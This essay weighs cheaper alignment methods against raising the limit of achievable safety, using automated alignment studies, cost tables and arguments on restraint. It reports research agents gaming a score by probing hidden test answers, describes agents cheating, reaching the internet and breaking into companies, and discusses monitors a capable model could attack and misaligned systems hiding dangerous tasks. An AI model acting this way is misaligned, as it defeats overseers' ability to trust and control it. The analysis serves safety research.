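AI agents have done much better on alignment problems where a score shows whether a method works. Wen and colleagues chose the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This bears directly on the ceiling because it stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

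Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, neither of which they had used to develop it. Their next best method worked on mathematics but made programming results worse. One of the agents' ideas gave no significant improvement when the researchers tried it in training Claude Sonnet 4, though this was only a simple first attempt.

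The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Agents worked out some hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

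*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs. For each one, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents had up to 48 hours to find a way to train it out of a small model without making the model noticeably less capable. On all ten, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the methods helped in almost every case. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results partly address the earlier worry that such fixes might only improve the scores the agents were working on.

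For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The conditions favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could choose the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

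Most of the agents' methods were variations on published ones. They used the same basic approach in 98% of their attempts for giving in to false beliefs and 95% for power seeking. The agents could be more original when the researchers accepted only unusual ideas. In two such runs, the benchmark scores were as good or better, but in the simulated conversations one method did much better and the other did worse. So far, using agents this way looks more like a cheap way to get the most out of known kinds of training than a source of the ideas needed at the harder levels of alignment.

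One experiment came closer to a working safety loop. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only some of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 was working to raise the score on the same test that produced the 65%, and that test covered only the ten known failures.

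Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may still improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try many ideas because each needed only about half an hour of training. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, so each test would take much longer. Other failures may be so new or rare that nobody has a benchmark for them, which leaves the agents with no score to improve. Both problems would slow the safety loop as more capable systems made it more necessary.

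### Checking the work

The most important alignment research may also be the hardest to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. The paper focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

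Deciding whether a new model is safe enough to use involves at least two such tasks. Nobody can safely test a powerful model by giving it a real chance to cause a disaster, so people have to judge what artificial tests show about real behaviour. They also have to combine many pieces of evidence that may contain the same mistake.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people initially think there is a 50% chance that a model is secretly pursuing its own aims. Ten studies then each find a result that is twice as likely if the model has no secret aims. If the studies are independent, the chance that it has secret aims falls to about 0.1%. If they all rest on one assumption, and so provide no more evidence than a single study, the chance is still 33%. In that case, a developer who treated the studies as independent would greatly underestimate the risk, even if each study's result were correct.

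Human researchers make mistakes like this too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch. Training an AI to win human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI researchers may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test. Copies of the same model are likely to miss the same mistakes, and they can produce more work than people have time to review.

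In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Alignment researchers may not get to run those experiments if a mistake leads a developer to deploy a misaligned system. Automated research could therefore raise people's estimate of the ceiling without raising the ceiling. That would be worse than finding no new method, because a developer who knows that research has failed can still decide not to build the next system.

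The agents that do the research would have to learn to perform these tasks well. One option is to train them on similar tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over, but confirming that it has requires checking the harder work. The other is scalable oversight, which breaks a difficult judgement into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues think existing versions have no good way to combine the smaller judgements when their errors are related. Anthropic hopes that progress on training strong models with weak supervision could help agents to evaluate work that is hard to check, but its experiment used a problem with one clear score.

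### Keeping the savings for safety

A developer that saves resources on safety may use them to improve capability instead. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher and promised its team 20% of the computing power it had secured. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a report that the company broke this promise. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. We should not assume that a company that breaks such a promise will put its savings into safety.

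The capability loop already competes for the same resources. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's tracking of its own research showed a record number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026. OpenAI said that computing power could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease. Computing power saved on safeguards would then be more valuable to safety researchers, but also to everyone else in the company. If cheaper safety leads the company to build stronger systems sooner, this risk compensation leaves researchers less time to raise the ceiling.

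The prospect of using AI to do safety research can even become a reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe the argument that more capable systems give alignment researchers better models to study and better assistants, so slowing AI development would slow alignment research as well. This makes delay less valuable, but it does not show that safety research speeds up as much as capability research does. One problem Carlsmith lists with "AI for AI safety" is the risk that it will give people cover for dangerous development.

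### When the better method is expensive

Help can also come from the other direction. Ceiling research may first produce methods that are very safe but far too expensive for ordinary use. Developers could still use them under the 2026 proposal, described earlier, to reserve expensive agents for the few tasks that could end in catastrophe. If a safe agent costs m times as much as an ordinary one and does a share f of the work, the total cost rises by

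f × (m − 1)

Making the most dangerous 1% of tasks ten times as expensive therefore adds 9% to the total cost, if those tasks account for 1% of the original cost. If they were long projects, each costing ten times as much as an ordinary task, they would account for about 9% of the original cost, and making them ten times as expensive would add 83%.

A developer could pay for extra checks while the agent works, or use a separate model built to be easier to understand. To need these measures less often, the developer can change how people and AI systems work, and also try to spot dangerous tasks. Companies already do this with money by giving a few trusted employees direct access to the bank account and having everyone else send them requests. The proposal suggests starting with critical work such as developing and deploying advanced AI. The expensive agents could also help train cheaper ones,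 so the developer would not have to pay for the expensive ones on every task.

The weak point is recognising the dangerous tasks in advance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk without safeguards is 20%, spread evenly over the dangerous tasks. The expensive agent removes 99% of the risk from each task it receives, but dangerous tasks sent to an ordinary agent keep all of theirs. The developer can catch more of the dangerous tasks by sending more tasks to the expensive agent, but it costs ten times as much as an ordinary one.

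| Share of work sent to the expensive agent | Dangerous tasks caught | Extra cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 9% | 4.2% |
| 5% | 95% | 45% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 99% | 180% | 0.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 900% | 0.2% |

If the acceptable risk is 1%, the cheap version of the scheme fails, even though the expensive agent is easily safe enough. Making that agent perfect would only lower the risk in the first row from 4.2% to 4%. Improving the sorting would help the developer more, perhaps with a cheap monitor like the probe that decides which conversations Anthropic's stronger classifier checks.

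Sorting dangerous tasks from routine ones is harder if the system doing the work is misaligned, because it may try to disguise the dangerous ones. Some dangers also build up from steps that are harmless by themselves. In automated alignment research, a small error in one of a thousand experiments might not seem worth an expensive check, but it could end up in the evidence that leads a developer to release a misaligned model.

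## How should effort be divided when nobody knows how hard alignment is?

While developers spend little on safety, making it cheaper usually does more good on average than research that raises the ceiling, even if there is a fair chance that the ceiling is low. Once developers spend a lot, raising the ceiling usually does more. If the ceiling is very low, neither is likely to be enough, and the remaining options are to find out early how hard alignment is and to hold back the most dangerous systems.

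### Three possible worlds

Suppose a funder can pay for one research project. Without safety spending, the risk of catastrophe (δ0) is 20%, but nobody knows φ, the share of that risk that known methods could remove. The funder thinks one of three worlds is real:

- **Easy:** φ is 0.99, with a probability of 40%.
- **Middle:** φ is 0.8, with a probability of 30%.
- **Hard:** φ is 0.3, with a probability of 30%.

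One project would halve the price of known methods. The other would close a third of the gap between φ and 1, raising φ from 0.3 to 0.53 in the hard world but only from 0.8 to 0.87 in the middle one. All these numbers are invented, and for now both projects cost the same and are sure to succeed. The table shows how many percentage points of risk each would remove.

| World | Price cut at z = 1 | Ceiling research at z = 1 | Price cut at z = 3 | Ceiling research at z = 3 |
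|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| Middle | 3.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Hard | 1.4 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| Average, weighted by probability | 3.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

At z = 1, ceiling research is twice as good as the price cut in the hard world, but the price cut is still better on average because it helps so much in the other two worlds. At z = 3, most of the removable risk is gone, and ceiling research is better on average. The two projects are equally good at φ = 0.48 when z = 1 and at φ = 0.87 when z = 3, and ceiling research is better at lower values of φ.

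If every point of risk counts equally, the funder needs to know only the average φ, which is 0.726 here. The gain from each project is linear in φ, so a funder certain that φ was 0.726 would make the same choices. Uncertainty about difficulty is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer either kind of research.

The best choice also changes as projects succeed. Starting from z = 1, the first price cut is clearly better than ceiling research. It raises z to 2, where a second cut and ceiling research are almost equally good, removing 1.7 and 1.6 points. The second cut raises z to 4, where ceiling research removes 1.8 points and a third cut removes 0.3. A funder with money for several projects should therefore usually pay for both kinds, starting with price cuts if developers have spent little.

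### When the outcome has to be acceptable

The comparison changes if the funder cares only about bringing the risk below 4%. At z = 3, the total risk in each world is:

| World | No project | Price cut | Ceiling research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Middle | 4.8% | 4.04% | 3.5% |
| Hard | 14.3% | 14.0% | 9.9% |

The easy world meets the standard without either kind of work. In the middle world, only ceiling research can meet it, because the lowest attainable risk there is exactly 4% and making safety cheaper can't reduce risk below that. Ceiling research therefore raises the chance of an acceptable outcome from 40% to 70%, while making safety cheaper leaves it at 40%. The hard world would need four such successes in a row from ceiling research to meet the standard.

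At z = 1, the price cut does better by the same standard. No world meets the standard without help or with ceiling research, but halving the price cuts the easy world's risk from 7.5% to 2.9%, which is low enough. A strict limit on risk is a reason to prioritise the ceiling only if developers already spend so much that the ceiling is what keeps them from meeting the limit.

Progress that falls short of the standard can also do harm. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* describes a "dangerous valley", in which better alignment makes a system safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for society. The developer accepts more risk than society would because other people bear part of the loss. Suppose a developer releases only systems with a risk below 10%. In the hard world, ceiling research would lower a system's risk from 14.3% to 9.9%, and the developer would release a system it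 would otherwise have held back.

### Projects that may fail

Research into new methods probably fails more often than research into making known ones cheaper. In the example, at z = 3, ceiling research is better on average than a guaranteed price cut if it succeeds at least 40% of the time. If the price cut has a 20% chance of failing, ceiling research only needs to succeed 32% of the time. At z = 1, ceiling research is worse than the price cut even if it is certain to work.

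A funder who cares only about the 4% standard should accept a much lower chance of success at z = 3. Ceiling research with a one in ten chance of success raises the probability of an acceptable outcome from 40% to 43%, and the price cut doesn't raise it at all.

But the chance of success probably also depends on the world. About three-quarters of the average benefit of ceiling research at z = 3 comes from the hard world, where researchers may be least likely to succeed. If they always succeed in the other two worlds, ceiling research beats a guaranteed price cut only if they have at least a 21% chance of success in the hard one. If they always succeed in those two but have no chance in the hard one, ceiling research is worth 0.4 points on average, compared with 0.7 for the price cut. Ceiling research is therefore most valuable if alignment is hard but solvable.

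The best division also depends on who else would do the work. Companies save money when safeguards get cheaper, so they often pay for that research themselves, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. If there is an 80% chance that a company would halve the price anyway, an outside funder who pays for the same research at z = 1 adds only 0.7 points on average. Ceiling research, at 1.2 points, is then the better choice if nobody else would fund it.

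Chris Olah's advice is similar. According to *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, he suggested pushing beyond "the present margin of safety research", towards methods that nobody would otherwise pursue and that reduce risk in at least some scenarios. Some work on making safety cheaper also fits this description. For example, customers may not pay for a cheap safeguard against a secretly misaligned model, so companies have less reason to develop it.

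### Anthropic's portfolio

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard alignment is and gives the company a different role in each.

In optimistic scenarios, the training methods of 2023 are already largely sufficient. Safety research then mainly helps people get the benefits of AI sooner, and Anthropic might move effort to problems such as widespread automation and shifts in international power.

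In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic focuses mainly on these scenarios because research is likely to make the most difference there. At the easier end of this range, it expects to make progress by improving existing techniques step by step. At the harder end, it considers interpretability the most promising approach.

In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more capable than people. Anthropic's role would be to gather evidence of this and persuade the world's institutions to prevent the development of dangerous AI. If the problem were slightly less hard, people might concentrate on safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime.

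This is similar to the reasoning of the funder who works on the middle world because it is the one where research can prevent a bad outcome. But Anthropic doesn't give probabilities for the scenarios or say how much effort each should get, so its portfolio doesn't show how to divide a budget.

A portfolio also works less well if actions that help in one scenario do harm in another. *Ten Levels* warns that a strategy that is necessary if alignment is easy could cause an existential catastrophe if it is hard. For example, Anthropic builds frontier models partly because it thinks much safety research requires them. This does little harm if alignment is easy, but if alignment is hard, it could speed up a race towards systems nobody can make safe.

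Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that his later essay added a five-part plan for legislation and some steps Anthropic had taken by itself. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, LessWrong user rahulxyz (2026) objects that the leading companies released several stronger models after agreeing that they should pace development, and had done almost nothing to slow down after a similar warning in 2023.

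### Cheap measures for a company that barely cares

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued for safety methods that require little from an AI company in a January 2025 post, *Ten people on the inside*. He imagines a rushed company where only ten employees are really worried about misalignment. The company lets them work as long as that is easier than firing them. They might have 3% of its computing power, and managers will undo any safeguard that makes other people's work harder.

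These employees could collect evidence of danger, add safeguards or do alignment research. Shlegeris thinks they could reduce the risk substantially, especially if people outside the company had already developed safeguards for them to use. He considers such a company plausible and worries that too much planning assumes a responsible developer with a large lead.

The three-world example supports this reasoning. If the ten employees can reach only z = 0.1, halving the price removes 1.3 points of risk on average, while ceiling research removes 0.2. Even in the hard world, the price cut is slightly better, removing 0.5 points compared with 0.4, because people who can barely afford the existing methods gain little from better ones at the same price.

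Some readers doubted that the employees could achieve much. One commenter, drawing on experience at Google, thought that almost every useful safeguard affects other people's work, and guessed that the team would get about 0.3% of the computing power. But he agreed that this would be enough for some useful work, and that the team could probably monitor the company's internal use of AI by checking records afterwards.

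By June 2026, Shlegeris had become less keen on this approach. In his Redwood Research post on trade-offs, he wrote that he still thought it reasonably likely that a few insiders using cheap techniques would be an important source of safety, but that he was relatively more in favour of pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. He also worried that taking the companies' perspective had biased him towards asking what people with weak influence can do rather than how to change companies' behaviour more radically.

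Bigger sacrifices could matter a lot. In the example, if the company spent ten times as much on known methods, going from z = 0.1 to z = 1, the average risk would fall by 7.8 points, about six times the reduction from halving the price. The risk in the hard world would still be 16%.

Shlegeris also thinks researchers should prefer safeguards that still work when a company adopts them half-heartedly. He likes AI control, which tries to keep even a misaligned model from doing harm, partly because outsiders can check it more easily than alignment. A commenter under the June post worried that AI systems' growing hacking ability could cancel many of the gains, because the monitors are software that a capable model can attack. In that case, the maximum safety attainable with cheap control methods would fall as models improved.

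### Working on the hardest parts

Other researchers want more effort on the problems that existing methods are least likely to solve. Jan Leike of Anthropic argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that developers are still aligning AI "on easy mode". People can understand what today's models produce, and they rely on this to create training data, examine a model's behaviour and measure progress. Once models do things that people cannot follow, developers would be trying to improve a score on a test they could neither inspect nor fully trust.

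Leike says that Anthropic has worked on hard tasks without clear answers but has made little progress. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also think that supervising systems smarter than humans is the crucial difficulty, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

Hubinger has put rough numbers on some of the dangers. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he recalls estimates from a talk in early 2024:

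- He gave a 5–10% chance that simply making models larger would cause catastrophic misalignment, without any further training.
- He put the chance at 10–15% that later training with rewards would accidentally select a misaligned character for the model.
- He put it at 20–25% for training on long tasks that affect the world, which could favour systems that pursue goals of their own.

These estimates suggest putting the most effort into the danger from long tasks, if research on each danger is equally productive. He thinks the size of that danger depends on whether developers train models on tasks long enough to reward such behaviour. Better ways to train away bad behaviour in short conversations might therefore not help much.

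In the 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner was already complaining that too few people worked on the central problem. He counted about 300 alignment researchers in the world and about seven people on OpenAI's team for aligning more capable systems. He thought most of the 300 were either working on theory with little connection to real models or using techniques that would predictably fail on superhuman ones.

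One commenter under Hubinger's post disagrees that the hard part needs more people, arguing that alignment is on track, partly because Anthropic is doing a good job, and that everybody else should "go do something else". The commenter's reasons include that today's models behave in human-like ways and that developers can combine many separate safeguards. On this view, φ is already high, and raising it further matters less than working on other problems. But the evidence comes from models that people can still supervise, so it has little bearing on the problem Leike describes.

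### MIRI's case against relying on technical work

MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, thinks technical research is unlikely to succeed in time. In 2023 it shifted its focus to policy and public communication, while continuing some research. MIRI wrote in its 2024 strategy update that it had become more pessimistic that alignment work could succeed unless governments secure more time for it.

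MIRI's position has not softened. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected outcome is human extinction. In May, MIRI (2026) repeated that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. In September, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the first anniversary of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a post of the same name. They described a summer in which groups of AI agents had worked together to cheat on tasks, get onto the internet and break into other companies.

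MIRI's pessimism is partly about how hard people will try. In the book review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls Yudkowsky's 2022 claim that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". Yudkowsky posted this on April Fool's Day, ostensibly as a joke.

The conclusion requires high confidence that research will fail. Suppose a successful campaign to stop AI development would remove the whole risk, and ignore the benefits people would lose. In the three-world example at z = 3, the average risk is 6.2%, so the campaign would need a 28% chance of success to do as much good as ceiling research that was certain to work. If the risk is instead 95% and no research can reduce it, even a campaign with a 1% chance of success does more good than either kind of research, because it lowers the risk by almost one percentage point on average.

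In a 2026 essay on capability restraint, Carlsmith argues that people concerned about safety should not give up technical work to concentrate on a ban. He accepts that doing so would make sense for somebody highly confident that humanity survives only with a ban lasting several decades, but he thinks nobody should be that confident. He expects that research could make a real difference in many scenarios, with or without restraint.

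### Finding out how hard alignment is

A funder who could learn how hard alignment is before choosing a project would do better than one who had to guess. At z = 3, they would fund the price cut in the easy world and ceiling research in the other two, raising the average gain from 1.7 to 2.1 points. At z = 1, the average gain would rise from 3.4 to 3.8 points. If spending a share of the budget on finding out shrinks the project by the same share, this knowledge is worth up to about 17% of the budget at z = 3 and 12% at z = 1.

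Knowing how hard alignment is would be much more valuable if people could respond by not building the system. Suppose holding back would be as bad for society as a 5% risk of catastrophe. A decision-maker who didn't know which world they were in would choose ceiling research at z = 3 and then build, with an average risk of 4.5%. One who knew would hold back only in the hard world, which would lower the average loss to the equivalent of a 2.7% risk. The knowledge is then worth 1.8 percentage points, about five times as much as when it only guides the choice of research.

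Anthropic has made this kind of learning one of its top priorities. It wants better ways to measure how safe a system is, as well as better ways to make it safe. In pessimistic scenarios, the failure of its safety techniques would be important evidence that the problem is insoluble, and better measurement would help convince other people.

Failed research can therefore still be useful. Suppose a project to raise the ceiling has a 60% chance of success in the easy and middle worlds but only a 10% chance in the hard one. If it fails, the probability of the hard world rises from 30% to 49%. Success on an easier problem may reveal much less. For example, successfully training models to be polite doesn't show whether a more capable system would deceive its overseers.

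Good tests are difficult to design because, as Anthropic warns, the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Suppose a test never raises a false alarm but misses the hard world 70% of the time. A reassuring result would lower the probability of the hard world only from 30% to 23%. Even with the option to hold back, the test is worth about 0.4 points, compared with 1.8 for perfect knowledge.

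Learning how hard alignment is can also be dangerous. Anthropic argues that some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers may need to build such systems to study them. This could speed up AI development and expose people to the danger they are studying. Waiting for clear evidence also uses up time that researchers could have spent on a solution, so a funder loses less time by starting both kinds of project and moving money between them as results come in.

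Shlegeris considers producing evidence of risk a core way to get a developer to sacrifice more for safety, if the developer shares his values but thinks the risk is lower. However, he expects the evidence to be confusing enough for developers to partly discredit it. A developer who learns how likely its models are to deceive it can also save its most burdensome precautions for when they matter most. *Ten Levels* suggests testing frontier systems thoroughly and studying how they work inside, because if alignment is very hard, that could reveal the difficulty and give people a reason to stop.

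### Holding capability down

Capability restraint lowers δ0 by keeping AI below the level at which the safety ceiling is too low. In the three-world example at z = 3, the middle world meets the 4% standard if people build a slightly weaker system, with a δ0 of 16.7% instead of 20%. The hard world needs a much weaker one, with a δ0 of 5.6%. Both figures assume that φ stays the same. Known methods would probably work better on a weaker system, so less restraint would be needed.

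A single company can restrain itself by building up a lead and then using it to work on safety, or by dropping out of the race and perhaps publishing safety research for others to use. Neither approach stops its rivals. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a government could make all the companies in its country slow down, with an independent body checking each new step. He thinks restraint between countries is much harder to achieve, though he points out that two rivals may each prefer to go slowly if they expect the other to do the same.

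People miss the benefits of safe AI during any delay, even a perfectly enforced one. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that considers only people alive today. If safe superintelligence would greatly extend their lives, every year of delay means some of them die too soon to benefit. Delay is then worthwhile only while it reduces the risk from AI faster than people die of other causes. Bostrom concludes that a pause should last a few years at most, even if the initial risk is very high.

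Bostrom assumes that people alive today face an average 2.5% risk of death each year. Carlsmith thinks this is too high and uses about 0.75%. He also thinks ignoring future generations would be a serious moral mistake. For civilization as a whole, he compares the fall in AI risk with the roughly 0.1% annual risk he assigns to other existential catastrophes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

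The table shows how many years of delay would be worthwhile in each of the three worlds at these rates. We assume that z is 3, that each year of delay lets researchers close a third of the remaining gap between φ and 1, and that safe AI would remove the background risk completely.

| World | Fall in AI risk in the first year | Background risk 2.5% a year | Background risk 0.75% a year | Background risk 0.1% a year |
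|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.06 points | 0 years | 0 years | 0 years |
| Middle | 1.3 points | 0 years | 2 years | 7 years |
| Hard | 4.4 points | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |

As in Gan's model, delay helps only if research makes progress in the meantime. Advocates of restraint sometimes want a formal proof of safety, or something close to it, before development resumes. Carlsmith warns against such absolute standards because they don't account for the downsides of each further year of delay.

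Real restraint may also not last long. Governments can monitor computing power fairly well, since only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the equipment used to produce them. But better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given capability requires. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that this requirement halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress might slow during a pause, or speed up if AI does more of the research.

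He thinks that a large coalition of countries could prevent dangerous development for at least a few years, and that these early years would be the most valuable for alignment research. Restricting research on algorithms as well might extend the pause but would require a frightening amount of surveillance.

Allowing safe development to continue is also difficult. An international inspector would need to see a company's most valuable secrets to judge whether its next system was safe, and rival countries might each fear that the inspector would leak their companies' secrets. If the countries shared everything instead, the leader would lose its advantage and secret projects could benefit from the shared information. A complete ban avoids this problem but leaves no way to approve a safer system later.

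Carlsmith worries most about how restraint could affect who holds power. Restraint can lead governments to merge AI development into a single project, or to rely on one country to enforce the rules with overwhelming military force. Democracies might also lose a lead to authoritarian countries. But an unrestrained race can concentrate power too, and a pause could give people time to prepare for that and for other dangers, such as biological weapons.

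MIRI's technical governance team would accept a much longer halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose stopping dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI. The halt would last until development could continue without risks such as extinction, war between countries and misuse.

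How long that would take depends partly on how people use the time. Yudkowsky and Soares would use it to make people smarter first. Carlsmith expects most ways of doing this to take more than a decade, because researchers would have to develop the biological techniques and the enhanced people would then have to do the alignment research. If restraint can last only a few years, it would probably end before that plan succeeded. Carlsmith would therefore use the time mainly to have AI systems do alignment research, if they are safe enough to trust with it.

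By late 2026, even some people known for technical work had moved towards restraint. Paul Christiano, who had distinguished paying the alignment tax from reducing it, warned in November that an AI takeover could come within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). Later that month, Herd and cousin_it (2026) published a debate, *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, about whether money and effort should go to alignment or to slowing AI development. They revised their statements in response to each other, and by the end they had persuaded each other on many points and their positions were much closer.
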